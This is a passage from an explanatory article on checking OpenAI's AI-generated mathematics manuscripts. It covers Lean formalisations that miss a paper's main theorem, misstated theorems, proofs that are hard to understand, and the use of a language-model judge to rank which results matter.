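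They do need to check what the code proves. Xena Project found that around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript sets out to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code checks only a corollary.

A small change to a theorem's statement can make it false. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If someone writes it in Lean without excluding zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert can spot this mistake in two lines of code, but some theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions.

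Even when the statement and proof are both correct, mathematicians must still decide whether the result is valuable to them. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) argues that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. One team working on sphere packing, the problem of fitting spheres together as densely as possible, received AI-generated code for its project and found it easier to start again than to clean up the code. By contrast, mathematicians have built on OpenAI's earlier solution to the unit distance problem, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart.

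A correct proof may also give people little understanding. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations for fluid flow, is correct, because it came with a Lean proof. But they call the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They say the October release contains astonishing and important mathematics, but they find most of its written explanations impenetrable. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes mathematicians advising OpenAI who called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

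Lean can't reduce the work of finding out which of these results matter. If a mathematician needed two days to understand and assess each manuscript, all 722 would take about six working years. A model might help mathematicians decide what to read first. Gangloff's tests on older papers compared results that later papers cited with uncited results from the same paper. Measurable features and a language-model judge together ranked the cited result higher 60 per cent of the time. That is better than guessing, but a mathematician who read only the top-ranked results would miss many that others went on to use.
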